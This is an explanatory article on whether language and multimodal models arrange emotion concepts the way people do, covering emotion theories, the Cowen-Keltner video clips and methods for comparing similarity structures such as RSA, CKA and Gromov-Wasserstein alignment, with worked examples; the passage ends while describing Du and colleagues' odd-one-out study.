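# Human-like emotion geometry in language and multimodal models, and what it shows about learned concepts

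## Emotion concepts and the idea of a similarity structure

An emotion concept is what someone knows about an emotion, including what tends to cause it, how it shows, and which other emotions are similar to it. Psychologists have long mapped how people arrange these concepts by similarity, with joy close to amusement and both far from disgust. More recently, researchers have given the same kinds of tests to large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words, to see whether their arrangement resembles the human one.

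In one such test, which psychologists call the odd-one-out task, a researcher presents three short scenes and asks which feels most different. If the scenes are a climber slipping on a ledge, a snake in a kitchen drawer and a baby laughing at a dog, most people would pick the baby. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave two models millions of such trials in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*. Even if a model nearly always chose as people do, that alone would not settle whether it has the concept of fear. It might sort frightening scenes from funny ones and still lack something else that having the concept requires, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

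The trials yield distances between items. Two scenes count as close if a chooser keeps pairing them, whatever third scene appears with them. The pattern of distances among all the items is the similarity structure, also called the representational geometry.

The idea of a similarity structure comes from work on perception. The psychologist Roger Shepard took people's judgments of how alike pairs of colours look and computed a layout in which distance stood for perceived difference. The colours fell into a circle. This layout has a biological counterpart in the three types of cone in the retina. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review of methods, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that for more complex material such as emotion, nobody yet knows the neural mechanism behind the dimensions of such a layout.

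Researchers usually compare whole structures, rather than check whether a model and a person give a scene the same label, because people and models use emotion words differently. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*. One rater may call "joy" what another calls "amusement". But if both place a clip of a dog near a clip of a cat, and a clip of an insect far from those two, they agree on how similar the clips are despite using different words.

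### Knowing, recognising, predicting and feeling

"Understanding emotion" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Knowing an emotion concept does not require feeling the emotion at the time. A person who has never met a bear knows that one outside a tent would frighten a camper, and also knows that fear is more similar to anxiety than to pride.

Recognising someone's emotion means inferring it from their face, voice or writing. Much of the engineering work on AI and emotion has this aim, and *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) surveys it as a field of its own.

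According to Asanuma and colleagues, to predict what a viewer will feel, a model has to identify what the video shows and then infer how a person would respond, which depends on the story and on what the viewer already knows. For example, a clip of a boy laughing as he torments a beetle expresses amusement but may well evoke disgust. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls the ability to predict viewers' emotions cognitive empathy and introduces a collection of 61,046 videos, with the sound removed, to test it. On average, 13 people per video marked the emotions it evoked in them. Because people can respond differently to the same video, the model has to predict the distribution of their answers.

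Du and colleagues start from the premise that the models' skill with emotional material comes from statistical regularities in human expression and not from phenomenal experience, the felt side of mental life. A model's choices among three clips could not confirm or refute this premise, so a human-like arrangement of emotion concepts does not show whether the model feels anything.

The human data used as the standard for the models also mix felt emotion with concepts of emotion, which Lin and colleagues call a very common conflation. A participant who rates a sad story may be reporting their own sadness or their judgment that sadness is the right answer. Brain scans do not automatically show which it is. In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020) scanned five people as they watched emotional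 clips. They caution that some of the signals may reflect an inference about the scene, such as that a landscape would inspire awe, even if the viewer feels none. Another imaging study, *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, reports that the emotions viewers perceive in a film often match those they feel, though how closely varies. So a model that agrees with human ratings of a clip may be matching people's feelings, their concepts, or an unknown mix of the two.

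### What makes emotion abstract

Du and colleagues class emotion among the non-sensorimotor concepts, whose content does not come mainly from the senses and muscles. Hammers share a shape and a use, and dogs share a body plan, so a system trained on pictures can learn much about either from outline and texture. The things that frighten people, such as a cliff edge, a spider or an unopened letter from the hospital, have no outline in common.

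The same event can produce different emotions in different people, depending on how each evaluates it. *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019) gives the example of a masked stranger approaching, which one person may take as a threat and another may not. Emotion words also vary in meaning between languages, and the paper uses a hypothetical case to show how this can mislead. A person from one culture sees an expression as 55% anger and 45% sadness, and a person from another culture sees it as 45% anger and 55% sadness. If each has to choose a single word, they will disagree, even though their readings are nearly the same. This is another reason to look at distances between emotions instead of labels.

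### How psychologists arrange the emotions

To call a model's geometry human-like one needs an account of the human geometry, and psychologists have several.

The discrete account holds that there is a small set of distinct emotions. Its best-known evidence comes from Paul Ekman, who travelled to New Guinea in 1964 with photographs of typical facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness. He told villagers short stories and asked which of three photographs fitted each. According to Cowen's summary, accuracy was between 80% and 90%, compared with 33% for guessing, and other researchers have replicated the basic result at least 140 times. Critics object to the artificial photographs and to the forced choice among a few options. Applied to models, the account suggests that a map of emotional scenes should divide into separate clusters.

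The dimensional account describes emotions mainly by their positions on a few continuous scales, usually valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) placed affect concepts around a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. He recalled in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016) that he first drew the circle on a chalkboard from intuition alone, before he had data. In one early study, described in Penn State's textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, he asked people to sort 28 emotion words by similarity, and the two dimensions emerged from the sorting. Barrett and Russell (1999) report in *The Structure of Current Affect* that the same two dimensions also appear in people's reports of their feelings, in the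 meanings of emotion words across many cultures, and in ratings of faces.

Psychologists have since moved increasingly towards a V-shaped layout, according to *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026). Neutral states sit at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions run up its two arms, because a state tends to be more arousing the more pleasant or unpleasant it is. Russell's circle has a place for states that are highly aroused but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, while the V leaves that region mostly empty. Both layouts barely separate anger from fear, because both emotions are unpleasant and highly aroused.

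Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner's semantic space theory tries to keep emotion categories while allowing gradual transitions between them. Cowen defines a semantic space by its number of dimensions (how many varieties of emotion people distinguish), its distribution (whether states form clusters or spread out between them), and the concepts that describe it best (emotion names, or broader terms such as valence). Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, collected people's reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 distinct varieties of reported experience. Names such as "amusement" captured the reports better than valence and arousal did. The boundaries between categories were fuzzy, with gradual transitions from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust, and from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. Cowen claims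 that the six basic emotions and the valence-arousal model each capture at most 30% of the variance in what people reliably report.

The number of dimensions is still disputed. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* (Han and Adolphs, 2024) reports that two or three dimensions explained most of the variance in ratings on 28 scales, even though some of the videos were the same ones that had yielded 27 dimensions in the other study. The ratings formed continuous gradients with no well-separated clusters, even for the six basic emotions.

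Lin and colleagues, whose team includes Han and Adolphs, attribute most of the gap to method. Cowen and Keltner gathered categorical judgments and kept every dimension that passed a test of statistical reliability, however little extra variance it explained. Han and Adolphs gathered continuous ratings and looked for the number of dimensions needed to account for most of the variation. On this reading, people's emotion concepts reliably support roughly 27 distinctions, but roughly three dimensions are enough to describe most of the variation in their experience. Lin and colleagues also report a sharper criticism, from Barrett and others, that Cowen and Keltner's 2017 analysis favours recovering the categories the researchers started with.

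The explanation seems plausible, and it means that AI studies have no single human geometry for a model to match. A model that could do little more than tell pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones might score fairly well against a standard with two or three dimensions, but it would do much worse on a test that required separating horror from disgust. The accounts are also more compatible than the dispute makes them seem, because points that lie close together in a continuous space can also form a cluster. Much of the disagreement is over how empty the gaps between clusters are.

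Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain has no dedicated module for fear. It builds each episode in the moment from more basic ingredients, including valence and arousal, and interprets them using concepts learned from past experience. On this view, the concept of fear is part of what makes an episode one of fear, as well as a way of describing it. For people, at least, this ties knowing an emotion concept to feeling the emotion more closely than the other accounts do. Concepts are still not sufficient for emotion, because the theory also requires bodily and affective states for them to interpret.

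### The Cowen and Keltner clips

Brain researchers and AI researchers now both use the videos from the 2017 study as test material. To collect them, Cowen and Keltner started from 34 emotion categories in the psychological literature, searched the web for phrases and situations related to each one, and took clips of 1 to 20 seconds from sites such as Reddit and Tumblr. The raters were 853 English speakers in the United States.

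*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes how people rated the clips. For each clip, between 9 and 17 people answered yes or no to each of the 34 categories, and the clip's score on a category is the share who said yes. Nine people per clip also gave ratings on 14 nine-point scales for dimensions such as valence and arousal, and the clip's score on a dimension is their average rating. Every clip has two profiles, one of 34 numbers and one of 14. Horikawa and colleagues played the clips without sound during their brain scans and counted 2,181 unique ones, while Du and colleagues used 2,180 from the same library.

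The clips have weaknesses as a standard. With nine raters, one person changing one answer moves a category score by 0.11, so small differences between clips are very noisy. The researchers also searched for clips by emotion category and then had people rate them with the same categories, which probably biases the collection towards a categorical structure. The original raters all came from one country, although *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* has since used the clips to compare North America, Europe and Japan.

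### Two kinds of model and three places to look

A language-only model learns from text and takes only text as input, while a multimodal model also takes images or video, and in some cases sound. Du and colleagues gave captions of video clips to a language-only model, Llama-3.1, and the clips themselves to a multimodal model, Qwen2-VL. Comparing the two bears on sensory grounding, the idea that a concept cannot rest on words alone and must have some tie to perception or the body.

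A researcher can read a model's geometry in three places. One is its choices, as in the odd-one-out task, which is attractive because no list of emotion words constrains the answers. But the task is slow (2,180 clips make about 1.7 billion possible trios), and Lin and colleagues warn that without clear instructions, it is uncertain which attribute participants are using to judge similarity. The same concern applies to models, since a model could group clips by the presence of animals and still appear sensitive to adoration.

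Ratings are quicker to collect. Asanuma and colleagues asked models including Gemini and GPT to estimate how strongly each video would evoke each emotion on a list, and treated each video's ratings as its position in a space. The ratings will hardly show a distinction if the experimenter's list has no word for it.

The last place is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. Choi and Weber recorded the activations of two openly available models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, while the models classified the emotion in written comments. For every pair of emotions, they then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using those activations. A more accurate classifier meant a greater distance between the emotions. Earlier studies of this kind used text, and *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language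 Models?* (2026) extends the approach to images of the same emotion categories. Activations do not depend on how the model words its answer, but reading them requires access to the network's internals. An orderly arrangement in the layers also does not prove that the network relies on it to produce an answer, so some researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes.

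## How two similarity structures are compared

Researchers can't compare a model's activations with a person's ratings number by number, because the two lists have no matching entries. A layer of a language model computes thousands of numbers for each comment it reads, while a rater may give 14 for each clip. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed a method that avoids this sort of problem. They looked for a resemblance between the relations among objects and the relations among their internal representations, rather than between each object and its own representation. They called such a match a second-order isomorphism. For example, the brain's representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more like the representation of a rectangle than that of a circle.

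By the same reasoning, a person and a language model can agree about emotions even if they encode them in entirely different ways, as long as both treat joy as closer to amusement than to disgust. Researchers measure that agreement in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same pair of systems. This is easiest to see in an example small enough to work out by hand.

### From coordinates to distances

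Suppose people's average ratings place four emotions on two scales, valence first and arousal second. Joy is at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), anger at (−2, 1) and sadness at (−2, −1). (Real ratings would not form such a neat rectangle.) The straight-line distance between two emotions is the square root of the summed squared differences, so joy and sadness are √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47 apart. Doing this for every pair gives the dissimilarity matrix, a table with one distance for each pair of items:

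| | Joy | Calm | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Anger | 4 | 4.47 | 0 | 2 |
| Sadness | 4.47 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Every distance appears twice and the diagonal is always zero, so the table holds only six separate numbers. In general, N items give N(N − 1)/2 distances, which is about 2.4 million for a library of 2,180 clips.

Suppose a model has learned only valence, so it places joy and calm at 2 and anger and sadness at −2. For the pairs joy-calm, joy-anger, joy-sadness, calm-anger, calm-sadness and anger-sadness, the human distances are 2, 4, 4.47, 4.47, 4 and 2, and the model's are 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. The model does not distinguish joy from calm or anger from sadness, so its score should be clearly imperfect.

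The choice of distance measure can matter a great deal. Asanuma and colleagues used cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows from zero and compares their directions but not their lengths. The result therefore depends on where zero is. If the raters had used nine-point scales with 5 as the midpoint, the same four emotions would sit at (7, 6), (7, 4), (3, 6) and (3, 4). The straight-line distances would not change. But the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between joy and sadness would be 0.024, barely more than the 0.018 between joy and calm, even though joy and sadness are opposites on both scales. Subtracting the midpoint first would make the distance 2.0 between joy and sadness and 0.4 between joy and calm.

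Ramírez warns more generally that such steps, taken before the comparison, can significantly change the resulting similarity structure. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed in *Representational structure or task structure?* that the usual way of estimating activity patterns from fMRI data introduces spurious structure into the table.

### Representational similarity analysis

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early use, which compared fMRI scans of people with recordings from single cells in monkeys as both species looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The two kinds of measurement have no unit in common, but each yields a table of distances between the same pictures.

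RSA takes two such tables with the items in the same order, lists the distances above the diagonal in each, and correlates the two lists. With Pearson's correlation the formula is

r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(bₖ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₖ − ā)² · Σ(bₖ − b̄)²]

where aₖ and bₖ are the k-th distances in the two lists and ā and b̄ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1. For people and the valence-only model, the top of the fraction is 11.93 and the two sums below it are 6.89 and 21.33, so r is about 0.98.

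The model scores very high despite lacking one of only two dimensions, because it captures the gap between pairs that share a valence (distance 2) and pairs that do not (4 or more). That gap accounts for most of the variation among the six human distances. A model that represented only arousal would have distances of 2, 0, 2, 2, 0, 2 and a score of about −0.34, even though it had learned a distinction that people make.

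*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found the same weakness in trained networks. It used RSA to compare many pairs of small networks, some trained on the same two tasks and others not. Ideally, networks that had learned the same tasks would have scored as most similar, but the scores could be misleading when some features influenced the representations more than others.

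Many researchers instead use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each distance with its rank and so is unaffected by any stretching that keeps the order. With this measure, the valence-only model scores 0.87 and the arousal-only model 0. But the ranks are coarse when there are few items. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026), a study of speech models, points out that a rank correlation over m distances can only move in steps of 12/(m(m² − 1)). For four emotions, with six distances, the step is 0.057, so a difference of 0.03 between two models would mean nothing.

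RSA compares only the pattern of distances, so doubling every distance in one table or reversing valence leaves r unchanged. If a model put joy and calm at −2 and anger and sadness at 2 but was otherwise like people, all six distances would match people's and its score would be a perfect 1. Its score would also be perfect on the other measures below. A shared geometry therefore doesn't show which end of the map is pleasant, and a researcher has to establish that separately, for instance from the model's ratings.

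A simple precaution against overreading a high correlation is to also score a deliberately poor baseline, such as a similarity table built from valence alone. If that baseline correlates at 0.98 with the human table, the same score from a model is no evidence that the model represents arousal.

### Procrustes alignment and the label-shuffling test

Procrustes alignment works on maps instead of tables. It turns one map, flips it if necessary, and enlarges or shrinks it until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points of the other map. It needs coordinates for each item. When a researcher has only a dissimilarity matrix, classical multidimensional scaling can recover them:

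B = −½ · J · D² · J

Here D² is the table of squared distances, and multiplying by J on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. Each entry of B is then the dot product of two items' coordinates, and the few largest components of B give a map of the items. For the human table, joy's row in B is 5, 3, −3, −5, and two components recover the original rectangle exactly, though it may be rotated or mirrored.

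Write xᵢ for the human position of item i and yᵢ for the model's, both measured from the centre of their map. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q and the scale s that minimise the leftover

Σ‖xᵢ − s·yᵢQ‖²

and reports R², the share of the human map's spread that the fitted model explains. The human points have a total squared distance from the centre of 20 (5 for each emotion). The valence-only model gets every horizontal position right and misses every vertical position by 1, which leaves 4 out of 20. So R² is 0.80. The arousal-only model gets 0.20. These scores are more informative than the RSA ones, since they add up and show how much each dimension contributes to the spread of the human map.

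Procrustes alignment can also mislead, because the analyst must choose how many dimensions the map has. Choi and Weber compared two-dimensional maps of a model's activations with human valence and arousal ratings for 17 emotion words. Structure in the activations beyond those two dimensions cannot affect the score from such a comparison.

Choi and Weber tested whether their R² values could be due to chance by shuffling the emotion labels on the model's map and rerunning the alignment, 2,000 times for each layer. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an R² at least as high as the true labels do. This test needs no assumptions about how the distances are distributed, which is useful when they are measured indirectly, as with classifier accuracy.

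The four-emotion example shows why such a test needs more than a few emotions. Four labels have only 24 possible orders. The valence-only model still gets 0.80 in 8 of them, because swapping joy with calm leaves its structure unchanged, so p is one third. Even an exact copy of the human map would fail, because 4 of the 24 orders fit perfectly and p is 0.17. Seventeen labels have about 356 trillion orders, so this problem disappears. But a significant result rules out only that the model's arrangement is unrelated to the human one, so a model that represents only valence could easily pass with 17 emotions.

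### Centred kernel alignment

Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) in 2019 for comparing the layers of neural networks. It starts from activations or coordinates with the average subtracted, and builds a table of products instead of distances. The entry for two items is the sum of the products of their coordinates, which is large and positive when they point the same way from the centre. For people, joy's row is again 5, 3, −3, −5. For the valence-only model it is 4, 4, −4, −4. If K and L are the two tables, then

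CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

and the result lies between 0 and 1. The valence-only model scores 256/√(272 × 256), or 0.97. The arousal-only model scores 0.24.

CKA favours the largest dimensions even more than Procrustes alignment does, because it weights each dimension by the square of its spread. Valence has four times the spread of arousal here, so it gets sixteen times the weight. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports this effect in real data. Compared with RSA, CKA inflated the agreement between models and a later visual region of the brain and reduced it in early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. CKA and RSA scores still correlated at 0.91 across brain regions.

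The table below shows another way the comparison can mislead. Its last column gives the valence-only model's average score over all 24 ways of shuffling its labels, which is the score to expect if the labels were assigned at random.

| Measure | Valence-only model | Arousal-only model | Valence-only model, labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Pearson | 0.98 | −0.34 | 0 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
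| Procrustes R² | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| CKA | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

A raw CKA of 0.40 would therefore be no better than chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for measures like CKA the chance baseline grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. This ratio is high in emotion studies, because a layer may have thousands of units while the list of emotions has 20 or so. Two networks that responded at random would then get a raw CKA close to 1, because random points in a very high-dimensional space all lie about equally far from one another, which makes the two tables look alike.

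Searching through layers also raises scores. If a researcher compares every layer with the human data and reports the best one, a deeper network has more chances to score well by luck. In their speech study, Khaous and Wisniewski found that choosing the best layer accounted for 46% of deep models' margin over simple baselines.

To address both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items many times and record each score. They then set a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, count any score below it as zero, and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. A researcher who reports the best of many layers must also take the best score across those layers for each shuffle. With this correction, the valence-only model's CKA of 0.97 becomes 0, because a third of all label orders score just as high.

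They used the method to test the claim that large networks are converging on one shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the networks still matched in which items were one another's nearest neighbours. For example, amusement might be among joy's closest neighbours in two systems, even if the distance between joy and grief differs.

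### Gromov-Wasserstein alignment

All the measures so far rely on knowing which item in one system corresponds to which in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein alignment starts without this information. It takes two tables of distances with the labels removed and searches for the matching under which the distances agree best. If D and E are the two tables, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of weight that goes from item i in one system to item j in the other, it looks for the T that minimises

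Σ (Dᵢₖ − Eⱼₗ)² · Tᵢⱼ · Tₖₗ

summed over all items i and k in one system and all j and l in the other. The output is the matching plan T. Afterwards the researcher puts the labels back and counts how many items the plan has paired with themselves.

For the four emotions and the valence-only model, eight of the 24 one-to-one matchings tie for best. All eight keep joy and calm as one pair and anger and sadness as another, but four of them match the human joy and calm with the model's anger and sadness. The distances show only that there are two tight pairs far apart, not which pair is pleasant.

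Adding a fifth emotion, amusement at (2, 0), removes this ambiguity because there are now three pleasant emotions and two unpleasant ones. Twelve matchings tie for best. They all match pleasant emotions with pleasant ones and unpleasant with unpleasant, in any order within each group. The plan therefore matches the kinds of emotion correctly, but matches individual emotions correctly only by chance. RSA cannot be used to distinguish these two levels of matching because it fixes the pairing in advance.

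When the human layout is symmetrical, even a model that copies it exactly can have a low rate of correct matches. An exact copy of the original four-emotion rectangle has four matchings with no error: the correct one, one that swaps joy with calm and anger with sadness, one that swaps joy with anger and calm with sadness, and one that swaps joy with sadness and anger with calm. With hundreds of items, there are too many matchings to check them all, so an algorithm has to search, and it may miss the best one.

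Asanuma and colleagues tested the method on people before using it on models. They split the raters of 550 clips into two groups and aligned the groups' tables blind. The plan matched 16.36% of the clips to themselves, compared with 1.0% to 1.2% when the same procedure was run on shuffled data and 0.18% (1 in 550) for random guessing. They also sorted the clips into ten categories by the emotions people reported, and 66.18% of the matches fell within the right category, compared with 17% to 19% for shuffled data.

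A plan that matched all ten categories correctly but paired clips at random within them would match about one clip per category with itself, or 1.8% of all clips. So the two groups of people clearly agree on distinctions finer than the ten categories. The category rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how many categories the researcher uses. With only two categories, pleasant and unpleasant, the valence-only model in the five-emotion example would score 100%.

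Researchers have also used blind matching outside emotion. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the geometry of a vision model to that of a language model without any paired examples. The resulting classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of object a picture showed 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

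### Noise ceilings

People's ratings are inconsistent, so even a perfect model would score below 1. The best score a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers usually split the raters into halves, build a table from each half's ratings and correlate the two tables. In Asanuma and colleagues' split, the tables correlated at 0.859, but the two halves' ratings of individual clips correlated at only 0.313 on average. People can therefore agree closely on the overall structure while disagreeing about individual clips.

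A ceiling of this kind is often too low, because each half has only half the raters and is noisier than the full data. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of the full data from the correlation between the halves, and raises 0.859 to 0.92. Khaous and Wisniewski apply this correction to their own reference data, following *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014). A model compared with the average of all the raters can therefore score above the uncorrected correlation between halves, as Gemini did on individual clips in Asanuma and colleagues' study, but this does not make it better at human emotions than humans are.

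Researchers can also correct a correlation for noise on both sides:

corrected r = r(model, human) / √(reliability of model × reliability of human data)

Suppose a model's table correlates at 0.60 with the human table, the human table has a reliability of 0.64, and the model's has a reliability of 0.81 because its answers vary a little from run to run. Dividing 0.60 by √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72 gives a corrected correlation of 0.83, so the underlying agreement may be much closer than the raw correlation. A flawless model that always gave the same answers could have reached a raw correlation of √0.64 = 0.80.

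The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates. If a small sample had given a human reliability of 0.36, the corrected value would have been 0.60/0.54, or 1.11, which is impossible. It seems best to report the raw score next to the corrected one.

High reliability also does not mean that the data measure the right thing. Khaous and Wisniewski give an example from speech. If software consistently gets a vowel's frequency wrong by an octave, the error appears in both halves of the data and the reliability estimate stays high. Emotion ratings could have the same fault, since raters who all report the expected emotion instead of their own will agree very well.

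### High scores from confounded stimuli

In the best-known criticism of RSA, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that two systems can respond to completely different features of the same pictures and still have nearly the same geometry, as long as those features vary together across the test items. For example, if glossy objects in a set of photographs also tend to be round, a system that detects only gloss and a system that detects only shape will produce similar tables.

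They tested this with an image classifier and photographs from ten categories. After training one network normally, they added a single coloured pixel to each photograph, with its position indicating the category, and trained other networks on the altered set. For one network, they chose the positions so that categories close together in the normal network's geometry also had pixels close together. This network learned to use only the pixel, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. Yet on photographs containing the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the normal geometry.

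A network that relied on a small patch in each image also matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. To address the objection that real confounds are unlikely to copy a brain's geometry, Dujmović and colleagues ran a last experiment in which they placed the pixels without looking at any brain data. They followed only the natural hierarchy of the categories, with animate and inanimate things in separate regions and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. With this placement, the network matched human visual cortex as well as a normal network did.

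This could happen with emotional videos. If the frightening clips in a collection tended to be dark, the sad ones dim and the joyful ones bright, a model that represented only brightness would have a geometry much like the human one. Nobody has a full list of the features that vary with emotion in Cowen and Keltner's clips.

Dujmović and colleagues object to inferring a shared mechanism from a shared geometry. They do not claim to have found such a confound behind any published result, and they write that their findings are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They recommend using RSA to test tables built from a specific hypothesis, such as that brightness explains the pattern. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they call for experiments that alter the images to remove confounds. For emotion, one such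 experiment could add horror scenes in bright daylight and check whether the model still agrees with people.

Defenders of the method can argue that a representation is nothing more than its place among other representations, a view Dujmović and colleagues discuss. Two systems with the same geometry would then represent things alike by definition, whatever features they use. But the pixel networks are a problem even on this view, because their agreement with a normal network depended on the choice of test pictures.

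Another answer is that geometry is meant to show what information a later stage of processing could read out, not the mechanism. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a full distance table, once the researcher has evened out the noise, captures the information available in any linear projection of the activity. Confounds in the pictures do not refute this claim, but it is more modest than the claims many papers base on an RSA score.

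*Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a more constructive reply. It accepts that RSA and CKA are sensitive to factors unrelated to the task, but argues that researchers can correct for them, and that networks which do well on hard tasks then share a core geometry. This approach seems promising for object recognition, where everyone can agree on the task. It is less clear how to apply it to emotion, because researchers do not agree on which features of a scene are relevant.

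The criticism continued at a vision science conference in May 2026, where Ramírez presented a poster titled *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles in Vision Science*.

### Same geometry, different workings

Even without confounds, two networks with matching geometry can differ internally. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to read handwritten digits. In some networks, a training penalty pushed each unit to specialise in one digit, while in the others most units responded to several. Both kinds read about 98.5% of the digits correctly, and their RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not differ significantly (RSA was 0.958 for one and 0.961 for the other). But the specialised networks read 28% of blurred digits correctly, compared with 32% for the others.

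Bertram and colleagues detected the difference with Gromov-Wasserstein distance. Unusually, they compared the arrangement of the units, based on what each unit responds to, rather than the arrangement of the digits. The similarity score fell from 0.96 to 0.50. Emotion studies generally apply the method to clips or words. Used that way, it starts from the same table of distances as RSA and could not have detected the difference.

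Two networks that do the same thing can also get a low RSA score. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studied simple linear networks, which can be analysed exactly. Many different internal arrangements can compute the same function. Unless something forces the networks into one particular arrangement, RSA scores between networks with identical behaviour vary unpredictably. Irrelevant noise in the activations can also lower the score, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives for one version of RSA. So a model might answer questions about emotions as people do even if its activations arrange emotions differently.

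### Choice of measure and choice of items

The choice among these measures can change a study's conclusion, depending on how similar the compared models are. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this on vowels, a case where, unusually, the right answer was known. Vowels have a well-established layout that depends on two resonances of the vocal tract, and researchers can measure it from a recording without any AI model. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment to compare 27 speech representations with this layout across fifteen languages.

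The measures ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as telling a trained network from one with random weights. Among the 16 trained models and simple acoustic baselines, the correlations dropped to between 0.78 and 0.91, and in English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes alignment was only 0.64. A finding that one strong model is slightly more human-like than another could easily depend on the measure used.

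The choice of vowels mattered more. Across random sets of five vowels, trained speech models led simple acoustic baselines by about 0.05 overall, but the lead differed by 0.146 on average between sets. Using more vowels did not change the average lead, but it made the ranking of models much more stable. With five vowels, the rankings of the 16 models from two random sets correlated at only 0.31. Emotion research has no reference as secure as the vowel layout, and these effects may well differ in size there. Still, a study of six basic emotions is in roughly the same position as a comparison of five vowels.

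Merging categories also made poor models look better. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowel categories into 12, every score rose, by 0.08 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03. The valence-only model is an extreme case, because merging joy with calm and anger with sadness would remove the only distinctions it gets wrong.

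## A map of emotion built from odd-one-out choices

A comparison of five or six emotion words can depend heavily on which words the researcher picked. Du and colleagues instead had two AI models make more than 12 million odd-one-out choices among 2,180 video clips. From each model's choices, they computed a map that gives every clip a position described by 30 numbers. They first posted the study in September 2025, and added choices made by people when they revised it in 2026 as *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*.

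The method comes from the team's earlier work on objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices to map 1,854 natural objects in 66 dimensions. Most of the dimensions captured something easy to name, and the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people.

### How the models chose

There are far too many possible trios to judge them all, so Du and colleagues took a sample. For each of the 2,375,110 pairs of clips, they drew three other clips at random and combined each one with the pair to make a trio. This gave 7,125,330 trios, only 0.41% of the total. Even so, each clip appears in about 9,800 trios and each pair in nine on average, and the map requires estimating only 65,400 numbers (30 for each clip).

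Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), judged all of the trios from video. It received small still frames, two per second for clips of up to five seconds, or about ten frames for a typical clip. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, judged 5.5 million trios from written captions. Du and colleagues stopped at that number because more trials no longer changed how many stable components they could recover.

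The prompt asked the model to play an expert in analysing the emotions in videos, describe the emotional response that each clip evoked, say which clip evoked a noticeably different one, and explain why. It also told the model to assume it had "the ability to feel specific emotions for each video". A model that describes feelings in reply is following that instruction, so its answers are not evidence that it feels anything.

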